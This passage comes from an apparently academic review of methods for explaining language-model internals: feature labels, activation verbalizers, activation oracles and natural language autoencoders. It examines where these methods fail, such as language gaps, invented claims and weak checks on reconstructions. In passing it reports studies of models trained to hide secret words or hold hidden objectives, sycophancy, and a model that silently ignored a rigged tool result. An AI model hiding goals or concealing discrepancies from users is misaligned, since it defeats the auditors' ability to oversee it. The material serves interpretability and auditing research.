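| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, the features missed 30.1 per cent of Serbian sentences on average, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on every version of a sentence about a Polish skier except the one in Serbian Cyrillic. The labels did not indicate these gaps. The pattern was the same with labels from a second explainer, Gemini Flash Lite, and in smaller Gemma 3 models.

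The fourfold difference probably overstates the effect. Karne chose features that were active on the English and Russian versions, which favored those languages. The Serbian rate was only about twice the rate for Russian originals. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is fairer, because neither was used to select features. Features missed Cyrillic about as often as Latin at layer 16 but 1.35 times as often at layer 53. The two versions have the same words and meaning, so only the script can explain the difference.

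A miss also shows only that the feature was inactive at the last token. It might have been active earlier in the sentence, where the athlete's name appeared.

### A wrong label or a narrower feature

Karne checked some of the features by hand and found that most labels fitted the passages with the highest activity, so the explainers seem to have described their examples correctly. The miss rates also barely changed when Karne put back the features whose labels described surface form. The gap between languages therefore seems to come more from the features than from the wording of their labels.

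The label "Olympic athletes" could still be right or wrong. Perhaps the feature represents Olympic athletes and the model failed to recognise one in Cyrillic, in which case the label is correct. Or the feature might represent Olympic athletes only in the languages and scripts the model knows well, in which case the label is too broad. This is the disjunction problem again, except that the feature is inactive on an input the label covers.

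Harding's "correct" intervention could help to decide whether the model made an error when the feature stayed inactive on the Cyrillic sentence. A researcher could increase the feature's activation on that sentence and ask the model what the skier does for a living. If its answers improved, this would suggest that the feature should have been active. If the model already answered correctly, another feature might serve the same function for Cyrillic text. Karne likewise suggests that a more general feature may become active when a specific one does not.

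Karne attributes the pattern to the rarity of Serbian, especially Serbian Cyrillic, in training data. English is the main language of 40 to 45 per cent of pages in recent versions of Common Crawl, a large web archive, compared with 6 to 7 per cent for Russian and under 0.3 per cent for Serbian. The order of the miss rates fits this explanation, but three languages are too few to test it.

For some uses, it doesn't matter whether the label is too broad or the model has made an error. In either case, an auditor who relies on a feature labelled "violent content" to flag messages can miss a threat in Serbian Cyrillic.

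### Exceptions that the examples leave out

A label can also fail within a single language. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes feature absorption, a problem that Chanin and colleagues identified and named. A feature seems to track a concept but is inactive in some arbitrary cases, where a different feature is active instead. The earlier feature for women's names that stops covering Lily is an example.

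Absorption occurs because autoencoders are trained to use few features at a time. Suppose an autoencoder has one feature for French text and another for French recipes. If the recipe feature's direction already includes the part that signals French, using it alone rebuilds the activation as well as using both, and activates one fewer feature. The French text feature can then stay inactive on French recipes, which a reader could not tell from its label or its strongest examples.

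Ordinary scoring will rarely reveal the exception either. The feature is inactive on French recipes, so they can appear only among the inactive passages, which researchers usually sample at random. If 2 per cent of all passages are French and 2 per cent of those are recipes, a sample of 50 inactive passages has only about a 2 per cent chance of including a French recipe.

Labels are often true of the examples they were based on but too broad for the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two cases from GPT-style labelling on Neuronpedia where the label was far too general. One label described instructions for web development, but the feature responded to code in Dart, a programming language, and new text that matched the label didn't activate it at all. Another label described third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

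The choice of text also matters. In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that the strongest examples for the same part of BERT could suggest different descriptions depending on the dataset. When van der Ben and colleagues compared scores across web text, Wikipedia and computer code, a feature's score in one collection was a poor guide to its score in another. Some of this variation is reasonable, since a feature for legal language would rarely respond to code. But the ten features with the highest simulation scores also overlapped less than expected by chance between the Pile and C4, two collections of general text.

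### What a feature does to the output

A label may describe a feature's inputs accurately and still mislead readers about its effects. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) show a feature that is most active on sentences about competition in business and finance. Increasing its activation makes the model write about war. Together, these two facts suggest a feature for trade wars and bidding wars, which neither would suggest alone. Some features have no simple description in terms of inputs. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation, though the passages that activate it have no obvious common theme.

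Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared ordinary labels with labels based on outputs. One of their methods needs only a single calculation:

w = W · LayerNorm(v)

Here v is the feature's direction, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and W is the matrix that turns the model's last activation into a score for every possible next token. The feature most directly promotes the tokens with the largest entries in w, and an explainer writes a label from the tokens with the largest and smallest entries. The other method amplifies the feature while the model processes 32 random passages, then gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most.

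Researchers tested every label in two ways. To test whether the label described the feature's inputs, a language model used it to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the feature was more active on average on the first five. To test whether the label described the feature's effect on outputs, the researchers raised the feature's activation while the model continued phrases such as "I think", then did the same with two other features chosen at random. A judge picked which of the three features' texts matched the label, with a one in three chance of guessing right.

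Labels based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly usually did better on the input test, and labels based on outputs did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests. The tests are fairly easy, since a vague label can pass the output test if it fits the feature's outputs better than those of two random features, so a failure is more informative than a pass.

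Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify*, explain why records of a feature's activity can't in general show what it does. Two models could behave identically on every activation that occurs in ordinary text, yet respond differently when a researcher changes an activation to one that ordinary text never produces. In the earlier two-entry example, the second entry was always 0, so no record of ordinary activity could show that raising it would switch the reply to French.

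What is missing is the model's sensitivity to the change. If Δ is the change to an activation h and F(h) is the model's output, such as the log-probability of an answer, the average effect of a small change is approximately

α = E[Δ · ∇F(h)]

The gradient ∇F(h) lists how much the output would change for a small increase in each entry of the activation. Guo and colleagues removed single features from four models and compared the effects with predictions from gradients and from a linear probe. When removing a feature had an effect, gradients predicted its direction correctly in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for the probe. Their study concerns how to choose features, not how to label them, but a label written from passages that activate a feature also lacks evidence of how the feature affects the output.

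Steering a feature can also have effects that one wouldn't expect from its label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature of Qwen3-1.7B whose strongest examples suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Without steering, the model disclaimed being a person or having feelings in 87.5 per cent of its answers to questions about itself. Going by the label, raising the feature should have kept or increased these disclaimers. Instead, the model began to sound like a contemplative philosopher at a moderately high setting, and the disclaimers disappeared at twice that setting.

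Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, so some of the change may be due to steering damaging the model's output. The result was cleaner in Gemma 2 2B, where pushing a similar feature in the opposite direction replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we". A planned search of the 50 Qwen features that best distinguished introspective answers from others, including this one, found no other coherent switches. The steering was also strong, adding about a third of an activation's typical size at every token. The label may describe what the feature does at its natural strength but not what it does when steered far beyond that.

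The effects of suppressing several features together are even harder to predict. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed the disclaimer feature along with two others, whose labels were about philosophy of mind and wonder. With any one of the three suppressed, the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup or explain how to change a tyre. Suppressing all three could reduce these instructions to sentence frames full of placeholders, an effect that nothing in the labels suggests. This happened in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when the researchers disturbed the activations by a similar amount in random directions.

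### Harder tests and better diagnosis

Lamsiyah and colleagues rank the evidence for a label by how easily it could have contradicted the label. The weakest evidence is a selection of passages on which the feature is active. Correct predictions on new active and inactive passages are stronger evidence, and the strongest comes from hard negatives and counterexamples. A hard negative is an inactive passage that resembles the active ones. For a feature labeled "French text", it might be a page of Catalan or an English article full of French names. A counterexample is a passage where the label predicts the wrong activity, such as a French recipe that leaves the feature inactive.

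Some newer explainers check for such cases before assigning a label. *SAGE* (2025) uses an agent that proposes several explanations for a feature, tests them on the autoencoder and revises them over several rounds. This should help with features that respond to more than one thing, because the agent can keep separate explanations for Socrates and Los Angeles. Its success still depends on which tests the agent runs, and an agent that tests only in English would miss the gap in Serbian.

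Controlled pairs are a more systematic way to find exceptions. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) made pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as the same bird with a plain belly and with a striped one. They matched groups of features to human-annotated attributes, then checked whether the matching features switched on or off when the attribute changed. Unlike the existing measures they tried, theirs reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. The method needs a list of attributes in advance, so it can't find a property that nobody annotated.

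When a label fails a test, researchers also need to know what to fix. Kim and colleagues built a tool that shows an expert several independently written labels for each feature, along with their scores and the feature's active passages. The expert sorts the failures into four kinds:

| Diagnosis | What has gone wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | Autoencoder |
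| Noisy activation | The active passages have no common pattern | Autoencoder |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a shared surface pattern, such as a word ending | Explainer |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, field or tone | Explainer |

Fixing the first two requires a different autoencoder, not a better explainer. To save time, the tool trains a classifier on the expert's decisions and applies it to the remaining features. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between explainers can be misleading, because language models may share biases. Karne's "Olympic athletes" feature would probably be judged well explained, since two explainers agreed on the athletes and the problem was in passages where the feature was inactive.

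In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) label features without using examples. They add a feature's direction to the activations of a language model they trained to describe such directions in words. The best version agreed with Neuronpedia's labels for 52 to 56 per cent of features sampled from across an autoencoder, and for about 80 per cent of a smaller set that the autoencoder's training had favoured. Agreement was much lower for features from later layers.

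This method doesn't require a new set of passages for every feature, but it still depends on the passages used to produce earlier labels. Meng and colleagues trained the model on Neuronpedia labels and judged it by its agreement with other Neuronpedia labels, all of which came from active passages. They filtered out labels that fitted their examples poorly, but a label can fit every example and still be too broad. For instance, a model trained on the label "Olympic athletes" could not learn from it that the skier in Cyrillic is an exception.

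## Whether generated explanations are true of the activation they describe

Researchers can test a feature label on new passages, because it applies to every passage on which the feature is active. A generated explanation describes a single activation, so there is less to test it on, and it usually contains many more claims than a label.

Suppose a model is given a letter in French, and a verbalizer describes one of the model's activations as "formal letter in French about a lease; the model thinks the user is French". This explanation could mislead a researcher in three ways. The verbalizer may have recovered the letter's wording from the activation and guessed the user's nationality from that, as any reader could. It may have invented the lease. Or the explanation may fit this activation better than any other and still misdescribe what the activation does in the model.

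### Information that the input already gives away

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether two kinds of verbalizer convey privileged information about a model, meaning information an observer can get by inspecting the model's internal states but not by prompting it. Patchscopes inserts the activation at the last token into a copy of the model without further training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the copy to answer questions about the activations at all the tokens.

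Earlier researchers had evaluated LIT and Patchscopes on simple facts, such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues added a baseline in which the same model received the input text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT and the baseline each answered 64 per cent of the questions correctly on average, and Patchscopes 38 per cent. With Ministral 8B, the baseline scored 68 per cent, LIT 61 and Patchscopes 27. A verbalizer could therefore do well on this benchmark without any privileged information, although the scores don't show that the verbalizers ignored the activations.

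A verbalizer doesn't receive the input text, but may be able to infer it from the activations. Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the text from the activations at one layer, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model and asked it the same questions as the verbalizer LIT. The Llama model did at least as well as LIT on four of the six kinds of fact.

To separate what the target model knows from what the verbalizer knows, the researchers wrote biographies of people who don't exist. They trained the target on the biographies and asked verbalizers that had never seen them about six attributes, such as a person's country and favourite food. The text that the target processed contained a person's name but none of the answers. In one version of the data, the attributes fitted the name, so that a person with a Brazilian name was likely to come from Brazil. In another, the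 researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and in a third they made up the names and the attributes themselves. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over the six attributes:

| What the target had learned | Baseline (no activations) | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the name | 15 | 23 | 33 |
| Shuffled attributes | 1 | 12 | 4 |
| Made-up names and attributes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

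LIT seemed to read the target's knowledge in the first version, but its accuracy fell sharply once the name no longer suggested the answer. When it received activations from the target that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones. Those answers came mostly from LIT's own associations with the name. Patchscopes did somewhat better on the shuffled facts, probably because it produces an answer at every layer and is scored as correct if any of them is right.

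The researchers also reversed the test by teaching the made-up facts to the verbalizer instead of the target. The target's activations could then supply only the name, yet LIT answered 12 to 45 per cent of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Whether they came from guessing or from the verbalizer's training, they didn't reflect anything the target had learned.

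The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence, because the target's activations may have contained little for a verbalizer to read. On a similar set of made-up facts, a linear probe trained on those activations was right only 18 to 38 per cent of the time.

If the verbalizer and the target have learned the same information, an explanation based on what the verbalizer learned will often be true. It still isn't evidence that the target has that information, because the verbalizer would have generated the same text for a target that lacked it. This matters most in an audit, where researchers want to find what the target has learned that other models haven't.

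### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a verbalizer that answers a researcher's questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the activations. The prompt contains one placeholder token for each activation, followed by the question. After its second layer, the oracle adds each activation v to its own activation h at the matching placeholder:

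h → h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The added vector therefore has the same length as h, whichever layer or model v came from.

Karvonen and colleagues got better results on invented biographies than Li and colleagues did. On their own version of the shuffled data, training raised accuracy from about 5 to about 14 per cent for three open models, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. They also tested 20 altered models, each trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. Each oracle was built from the original model, which had never seen the biographies or the secrets, so the information behind its correct answers must have come from the activations. Verbalizers can therefore convey privileged information, but most of these answers were wrong, and Karvonen and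 colleagues warn that an oracle will often answer even when its confidence is low.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, found less encouraging results on tasks closer to safety research. They collected 54 short pieces of text, such as "No, because it's a", that a model had written both when it had a complete problem and when the problem lacked a necessary measurement. The oracle gave the same classification for both situations in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified what was missing. This suggests that the oracle relied on the words it could recover from the activations. The evidence would be stronger if a probe could distinguish the two situations using the same activations, because the activations may not have encoded the difference.

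Jakkli and colleagues also asked an oracle what Qwen3, a Chinese model, was withholding about subjects it tends to censor, such as Tiananmen Square. An ordinary copy of Qwen3 that read only the conversation usually did about as well, and the oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations. In another test, the researchers pushed the model slightly towards the concept of pirates, and the oracle detected the change at a strength where a language model that read only the output did not.

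The wording of a question can also change the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles from their verbalizers and found that simple rewordings shifted scores by up to ten per cent in either direction. When asked to explain a model's response to a query about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a false explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers suspect that a question gives the oracle a cue to build a false answer around, which a verbalizer doesn't have when it writes a free description.

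Part of the sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that oracles made from Qwen models tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions. On one test for sycophancy, an oracle was right 50 per cent of the time, the same as guessing. But it tended to give "Yes" a higher probability relative to "No" when the model was being sycophantic, and by this measure its AUROC was 0.83. The activations had shifted the oracle's probabilities, though not enough to change its answer from "No". The AUROC also varied less than accuracy when the researchers reworded the question.

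For open questions, Bauer and colleagues suggest sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree. On a secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6 per cent of the time. When they required at least 80 per cent agreement among ten answers, they kept only 19.4 per cent of the cases, but 94.3 per cent of those were right. This filters out guesses that vary from one sample to the next. It would not remove an error that the oracle makes every time, such as one based on a stereotype about a name.

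### Oracles that miss what was always there

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on a particular model's own activations made it worse at reading that model, the opposite of what an auditor might expect. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to use one of five secret words, including "leaf" and "moon", without stating it. They compared oracles trained on the original model, on a copy with the same secret, and on a copy with a different secret.

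The difference was clearest for copies that gave helpful hints and were trained only on the secret-word game. The original oracle named the secret word 94 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret and only 35 per cent for those trained on a copy with the same secret. The blind spot was specific to the word, not to the model being read. When a copy had learned both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on the "leaf" copy gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and an oracle trained on the "moon" copy did the reverse.

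The information still reached the oracle. A probe on one of the oracle's late layers identified the secret far more often than chance, and removing the effects of the new training from layers 18 to 23 restored much of the right word's probability. The probe result needs some caution, because Bersia and Gaintseva point out that their similar probes on the altered copies may have detected which copy an activation came from instead of the word. The study also covers only one base model and five words. For copies trained to refuse all questions about the secret, every oracle did worse and the differences between them were small.

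A likely cause is that the secret was present in almost every activation the oracle saw in training but was never the answer to a question, so the oracle learned to ignore it. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) could have a similar weakness. A property that is the same in every activation adds nothing to the variance that the reconstruction score measures, so mentioning it doesn't improve the verbalizer's score. An auditor could be looking for just such a property, for example a goal that the model has in every conversation. The weakness isn't inevitable, since in the audit of the model with a hidden objective, explanations mentioned reward model biases even on some generic prompts.

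### Invented details

Researchers can check an explanation's claims about the input against the input itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for Opus 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted the checkable claims from each explanation, judged whether the text supported them, and sorted them by how specific they were. It made some mistakes, but the researchers found it generally reliable.

Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about its details. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, an explanation might have the right subject but include a source that doesn't appear in the text. Most false claims were at least related to the text.

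This supports the researchers' advice to read explanations for their themes, but themes are also easier to get right because they are true of more texts. Denamganaï measures how informative a claim c is by

I(c) = −log μ(c)

where μ(c) is the share of activations of which the claim is true. With logarithms to base 2, a theme that fits one activation in four carries 2 bits, and a detail that fits one in 1,024 carries 10. The claim that the model is processing text is always true and carries none. A researcher who keeps only the themes will therefore make fewer errors but also learn less from each explanation.

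Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also generated explanations for the last ten tokens of each text, and found that claims about the final token were more likely to be true if they also appeared at earlier tokens. Like agreement between an oracle's answers, this repetition is most useful for screening out false claims that vary at random. Neighbouring activations have much in common, so a verbalizer with a fixed wrong association could repeat the same false claim at all ten tokens.

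Training for better reconstruction made the explanations more informative on other tests, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. In the smaller experiment by Zhang and Turner, training made the problem worse. According to Denamganaï's summary, 21 per cent of the ordinary verbalizer's claims were plausible at the start of reinforcement learning and 7.6 per cent at the end.

### Deleting one claim at a time

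If a false claim doesn't help to rebuild the activation, deleting it shouldn't raise the reconstruction error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured the change in this error. On average, deleting true claims raised it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims that were related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. The results for single texts were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on any one claim.

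Šekrst and Geld argue from the order of these effects that the reconstructor responds to a claim's wording rather than its truth. If it responded to truth, related and unrelated false claims should be equally useless. On their account, a false claim about the right dynasty helps because its wording moves the reconstruction towards the right region of the activation space, and true claims help most because they are usually closest to that region. They add that if the score favoured true claims, further training should have made false ones rarer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected this decline but didn't find it.

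The flat rate is the stronger part of this argument. A reconstructor that was sensitive to truth could still get useful information from a false claim that was partly true, such as one with the right dynasty but the wrong king. It's harder to explain why thousands of training steps didn't remove false claims if true ones were more useful. However, the advantage of a single true claim may be too small and noisy to affect training.

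All of these results concern claims about the input text. Claims that a model is planning to mislead a user can't be checked against a transcript, and a verbalizer's error rate for them could be higher or lower than for claims about Korean history.

### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld are more concerned about claims that reconstruction can't test than about false claims about the text, which are easy to expose. They divide an explanation into a part that identifies the activation and a part that characterises it by describing what it does. Their example is an explanation that a state "fires on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'" and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The words identify the state, and the claim about the decision characterises it. If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the words alone, the claim about the decision could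 be missing or false without lowering the score. For example, the explanation could instead describe the model as estimating the reader's social class and get the same score.

Šekrst and Geld make the same point with the Dallas experiment, in which Claude seemed to identify Texas on the way to its answer. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first shows how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. A reconstructor that recovered only what the phrases have in common would score them equally. Šekrst and Geld admit that this is an idealisation, because a real activation contains much more than Texas and the two phrases would not produce identical reconstructions.

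The edited explanations described earlier seem to count against Šekrst and Geld. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" or "rewarded" to "penalized" changed what Opus 4.6 wrote, which could not have happened if descriptive words had no effect on the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld accept that such words can move the reconstruction, but reply that the score depends only on where the words move it. A word that misdescribed the state but moved the reconstruction to the same region would have scored just as well.

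This reply is convincing, and the reward experiment is weaker evidence against them than it first appears. The claim that even numbers are rewarded restates the system prompt, so it is a claim about the input. The rabbit edit comes closer to testing a description of the model's processing, because the explanation gave the word as the likely ending before it had appeared. Both experiments show that the reconstructor is sensitive to some of the words that matter, which rules out the extreme case where it ignores everything except the identifying words.

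The argument's division into two parts is also too sharp. "About to end the line with 'rabbit'" describes what the model is doing and also helps to identify the activation, because the activation would be different if the plan were. Suppose a model sometimes writes "unfortunately" to soften bad news and sometimes because it is quoting a letter. If the activations differ between the two cases, a verbalizer that correctly describes the difference will get a better reconstruction. A true description can therefore score higher than a false one when the model's activations vary with the thing described and the reconstructor has learned to connect the words with that variation. Šekrst and Geld are right that the training doesn't guarantee this, and experiments are needed to find out how often it happens.

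### Rivals that differ in one claim

Denamganaï tested how well reconstruction can tell a true description from a false one, using the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The test starts from a reader who wants to know which of several accounts of an activation is true. Because human readers would be too slow, the reconstructor takes their place and gives each account c a score:

s(c) = cos(AR(c), h)

AR(c) is the reconstruction from the account, and h is the real activation. This should favour the NLA, because the reconstructor was trained together with the verbalizer and the score uses the real activation, which a human reader never sees.

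For each of 40 conversations, Denamganaï first compared the explanation with eight that the verbalizer had written for other conversations. The right explanation scored higher in all 320 comparisons. Denamganaï reports a similar result from Chalnev, in which explanations were matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time.

For the harder comparison, another model rewrote each explanation to make one claim false, leaving almost everything else unchanged. For example, one explanation correctly described a user's interest in trademark compliance, and the altered version replaced "trademark" with "copyright". The original explanation scored higher than the altered one only 60.2 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The standard error was 6.7 points over 35 conversations.

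The reason is partly geometrical. The reconstruction typically misses the real activation by about 22 degrees, and changing one word moves it by only 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. For a movement at exactly right angles, the new error e is given by

cos e = cos 22° × cos 1.6°

which makes e about 22.06 degrees. The false claim therefore costs only about 0.06 degrees, the same as the average that Denamganaï measured for one-claim rivals. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true cost 1.78 degrees, about 30 times as much. By this score, a true account in different words looks worse than a false account in nearly the same words.

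The rival accounts, though false, were still recognisable as descriptions of their conversations. When the reconstructor matched an account to one of the 40 activations, it chose correctly 94.9 per cent of the time with the false accounts and 95 per cent with the originals. This is close to the situation Šekrst and Geld describe, in which an account identifies the right activation whether or not it is true.

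### How much the 60 per cent result can bear

The result is only about one and a half standard errors above chance. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 47.1 to 72.8 per cent, so the reconstructor might detect false claims no better than chance or nearly three times in four. Meaning may matter a little, because the original won only 48 to 51 per cent of the time when Denamganaï swapped single words by six mechanical methods that weren't designed to make a claim false. A larger sample could establish whether the difference is real.

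All the results also come from one released NLA for a fairly small model. The test used a single activation from each conversation, two tokens before the end, and details from early in the conversation may not be recoverable from that activation. A judge found that only 48 per cent of the rewriting model's one-claim rewrites changed the meaning. Denamganaï left out the others, which included changing "benefits" to "advantages".

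The most serious weakness is the assumption that the verbalizer's original explanation is true. Denamganaï checked that the new content in each rival didn't appear in the conversation, but didn't check the original content against the conversation. In Zhang and Turner's experiment with the same kind of model, most of the verbalizer's claims were implausible. If the released NLA has even part of this problem, some comparisons were between two false claims, with no correct choice for the reconstructor to make. This would pull the result towards 50 per cent and make the reconstructor look worse than it is. Repeating the test with only the original claims that the conversation supports would remove the problem.

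The experiment also measures the reconstructor, not the verbalizer. A verbalizer might write "trademark" correctly every time, even if replacing it with "copyright" would barely change the reconstruction. But the result does undermine the use of a good reconstruction as evidence for a particular claim in the text. This is a serious objection to the reconstruction view, which offers no other evidence that the text is right.

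Every rival concerned something a person could settle by reading the conversation. Denamganaï argues that these are the easy cases, so poor results on them give no reason to expect better results for claims about a model's plans. That seems fair, though an intention might in principle be represented more clearly in an activation than one detail of a long conversation. Reading the conversation is also the natural comparison, and Denamganaï hasn't yet run it. A summary of a conversation is enough to distinguish it from others, which is a simple explanation for the perfect score against other conversations. Denamganaï cites Anurin's conclusion that the released NLAs largely summarise their input.

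### Explanations as hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using explanations to generate hypotheses and testing these by other methods. They don't claim that a reconstruction proves an explanation true. In one case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and used that instead of the tool's result. An attribution graph then showed that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, and that they influenced the answer more than the tool's output did.

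A high rate of false claims matters less when explanations are used to generate hypotheses, because a hypothesis can be worth testing even if its source is unreliable. The researchers also argue that a free description can suggest things nobody would have asked about. In their example, descriptions suggested that a model was treating its English-speaking user as Russian, which led them to faulty training data. They doubt that any prepared question would have done so. A free description that mentions Russian is also better evidence than an oracle answering "yes" when asked whether the user is Russian, because the question suggests the answer.

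Šekrst and Geld accept all this for ordinary behaviour but object that the advice fails where people most need the tool. An arithmetic error can be traced in other ways, but when a production model may have a hidden goal or be deceiving its users, there is usually no independent record of its goals. Researchers know the right answer only for models in which they planted the goal themselves. Without a way to test an explanation, it is still only a hypothesis, but readers may treat it as a finding because it is written in fluent English.

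The objection is right about beliefs and goals in the full sense, but it doesn't rule out every check. Šekrst and Geld themselves suggest editing the doubtful claim, as in the rabbit experiment, which requires no record of the model's goals. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score is no evidence for the claim. If it does change, the researcher can test whether the edit changes the model's behaviour as the claim predicts. For instance, if an explanation mentions a goal of promoting one company's products, editing the goal out should make the model recommend them less. That result would show that the state affects the recommendations, but not that it is a goal.

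They also propose two changes to how researchers report explanations. First, claims that identify an activation should appear in a separate field from claims about what it does, and the latter should be marked as hypotheses until an intervention supports them. Second, each explanation should come with the verbalizer's error rate on claims that people can check, as a minimum estimate of its error rate on the rest. The error rate would be a useful warning, but calling it a minimum assumes that a verbalizer is no more accurate about a model's processing than about its input, which is plausible but hasn't been shown.

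### Training and testing against false accounts

If training never asks an explanation to rule anything out, one remedy is to make it do so. Denamganaï proposes adding a second objective in which a true account of the activation competes with false ones. A typical loss for such a contest is

max(0, γ − s(c₀) + max s(cₖ))

where c₀ is the true account, the cₖ are the false ones and γ is a chosen margin. The loss is zero only if the true account beats the best of its rivals by at least γ. With a margin of 0.1, a true account that scores 0.93 against a rival's 0.92 would still have a loss of 0.09, so training would push the two scores further apart. Denamganaï suggests starting from the released NLAs but hasn't trained one this way.

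The proposal requires accounts that researchers know to be true or false, and these are easy to produce only for claims about the input. Training on them could make a verbalizer more accurate about trademarks and copyright without improving its claims about plans. A model also has to write the false accounts, and the scorer might learn to detect that model's style instead of the falsehoods, as a probe for lies can learn to detect an instruction to lie.

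Bauer and colleagues tried a related remedy for oracles. They suspect that one widely used training set encourages guessing, because many of its questions are about details of a prompt that the activations may not contain. They replaced it with questions about what a model would later write in its reasoning, chosen to be hard to answer from the preceding text but plausibly answerable from the activations. This raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and further changes raised it to 0.435. The oracles became less vague but still often invented details.

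Denamganaï recommends comparing each explanation with equally specific false accounts, since an NLA can have perfect retrieval and still do little better than chance on this test. Researchers could also run the test on probes, oracles and people who read only the transcript, and report how much better each tool does than those people.

Such a test should include claims that the transcript can't settle, so researchers have to create the internal state themselves. Denamganaï suggests, for instance, pushing a model's activations towards one of two personalities while keeping the transcript the same. Anyone who read only the transcript would have to guess which personality was active, so a verbalizer that did better than guessing would have to be using the activation. The researchers would first need to confirm, without using the verbalizer, that the push had changed the model's personality,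 for example by judging what the model wrote next.

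## What survives when the steps are joined, and the case of evaluation awareness

A claim about what a model represents usually depends on several tools used in sequence. Researchers tend to check each tool separately and assume that the chain is about as reliable as its parts. Suppose a feature follows French text closely, and predictions made from the feature's label follow the feature closely. Those predictions may still hardly follow French text at all.

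### Two good links can make a poor chain

Let P be how French a passage is, F the feature's activation on it, and L the activation that a scorer predicts from the label. Over a set of passages, each of these is a list of numbers, and once the averages are subtracted, the correlation between two lists is the cosine of the angle between them. If P is at an angle α from F, and L is at an angle β from F, then P and L can be as far apart as α + β. With a = cos α and b = cos β, both positive, the lowest possible correlation between P and L is

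cos(α + β) = ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Two links of 0.8 therefore guarantee only that the end-to-end correlation is at least 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. With two links of 0.7, the minimum is 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02, so the end-to-end correlation might not be positive.

The worst case occurs when F = u, P = 0.8u + 0.6v and L = 0.8u − 0.6v, where u and v are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. F then has a correlation of 0.8 with both P and L, but the correlation between P and L is only 0.28. For example, v could be informality if the French in the sample came mostly from chat messages but the label was "formal French text".

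The more links a chain has, the stronger each link must be to guarantee a positive correlation between its two ends. If all the links are equally strong, each correlation must exceed 0.71 in a chain of two links, 0.87 in a chain of three and 0.92 in a chain of four.

The guarantee is stronger for yes-or-no judgements that each come out "yes" half the time. A correlation of 0.8 between two such judgements means that they agree in 90 per cent of cases. In a chain of two such links, the first and last judgements therefore disagree in at most 20 per cent of cases, so their correlation is at least 0.6.

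If the parts of P and L that F fails to explain are uncorrelated, the square-root term is zero and the correlations multiply. Two links with correlations of 0.8 then give an overall correlation of 0.64, and four give 0.41. But this assumption is hard to defend when one family of language models writes the labels, scores them and judges the results.

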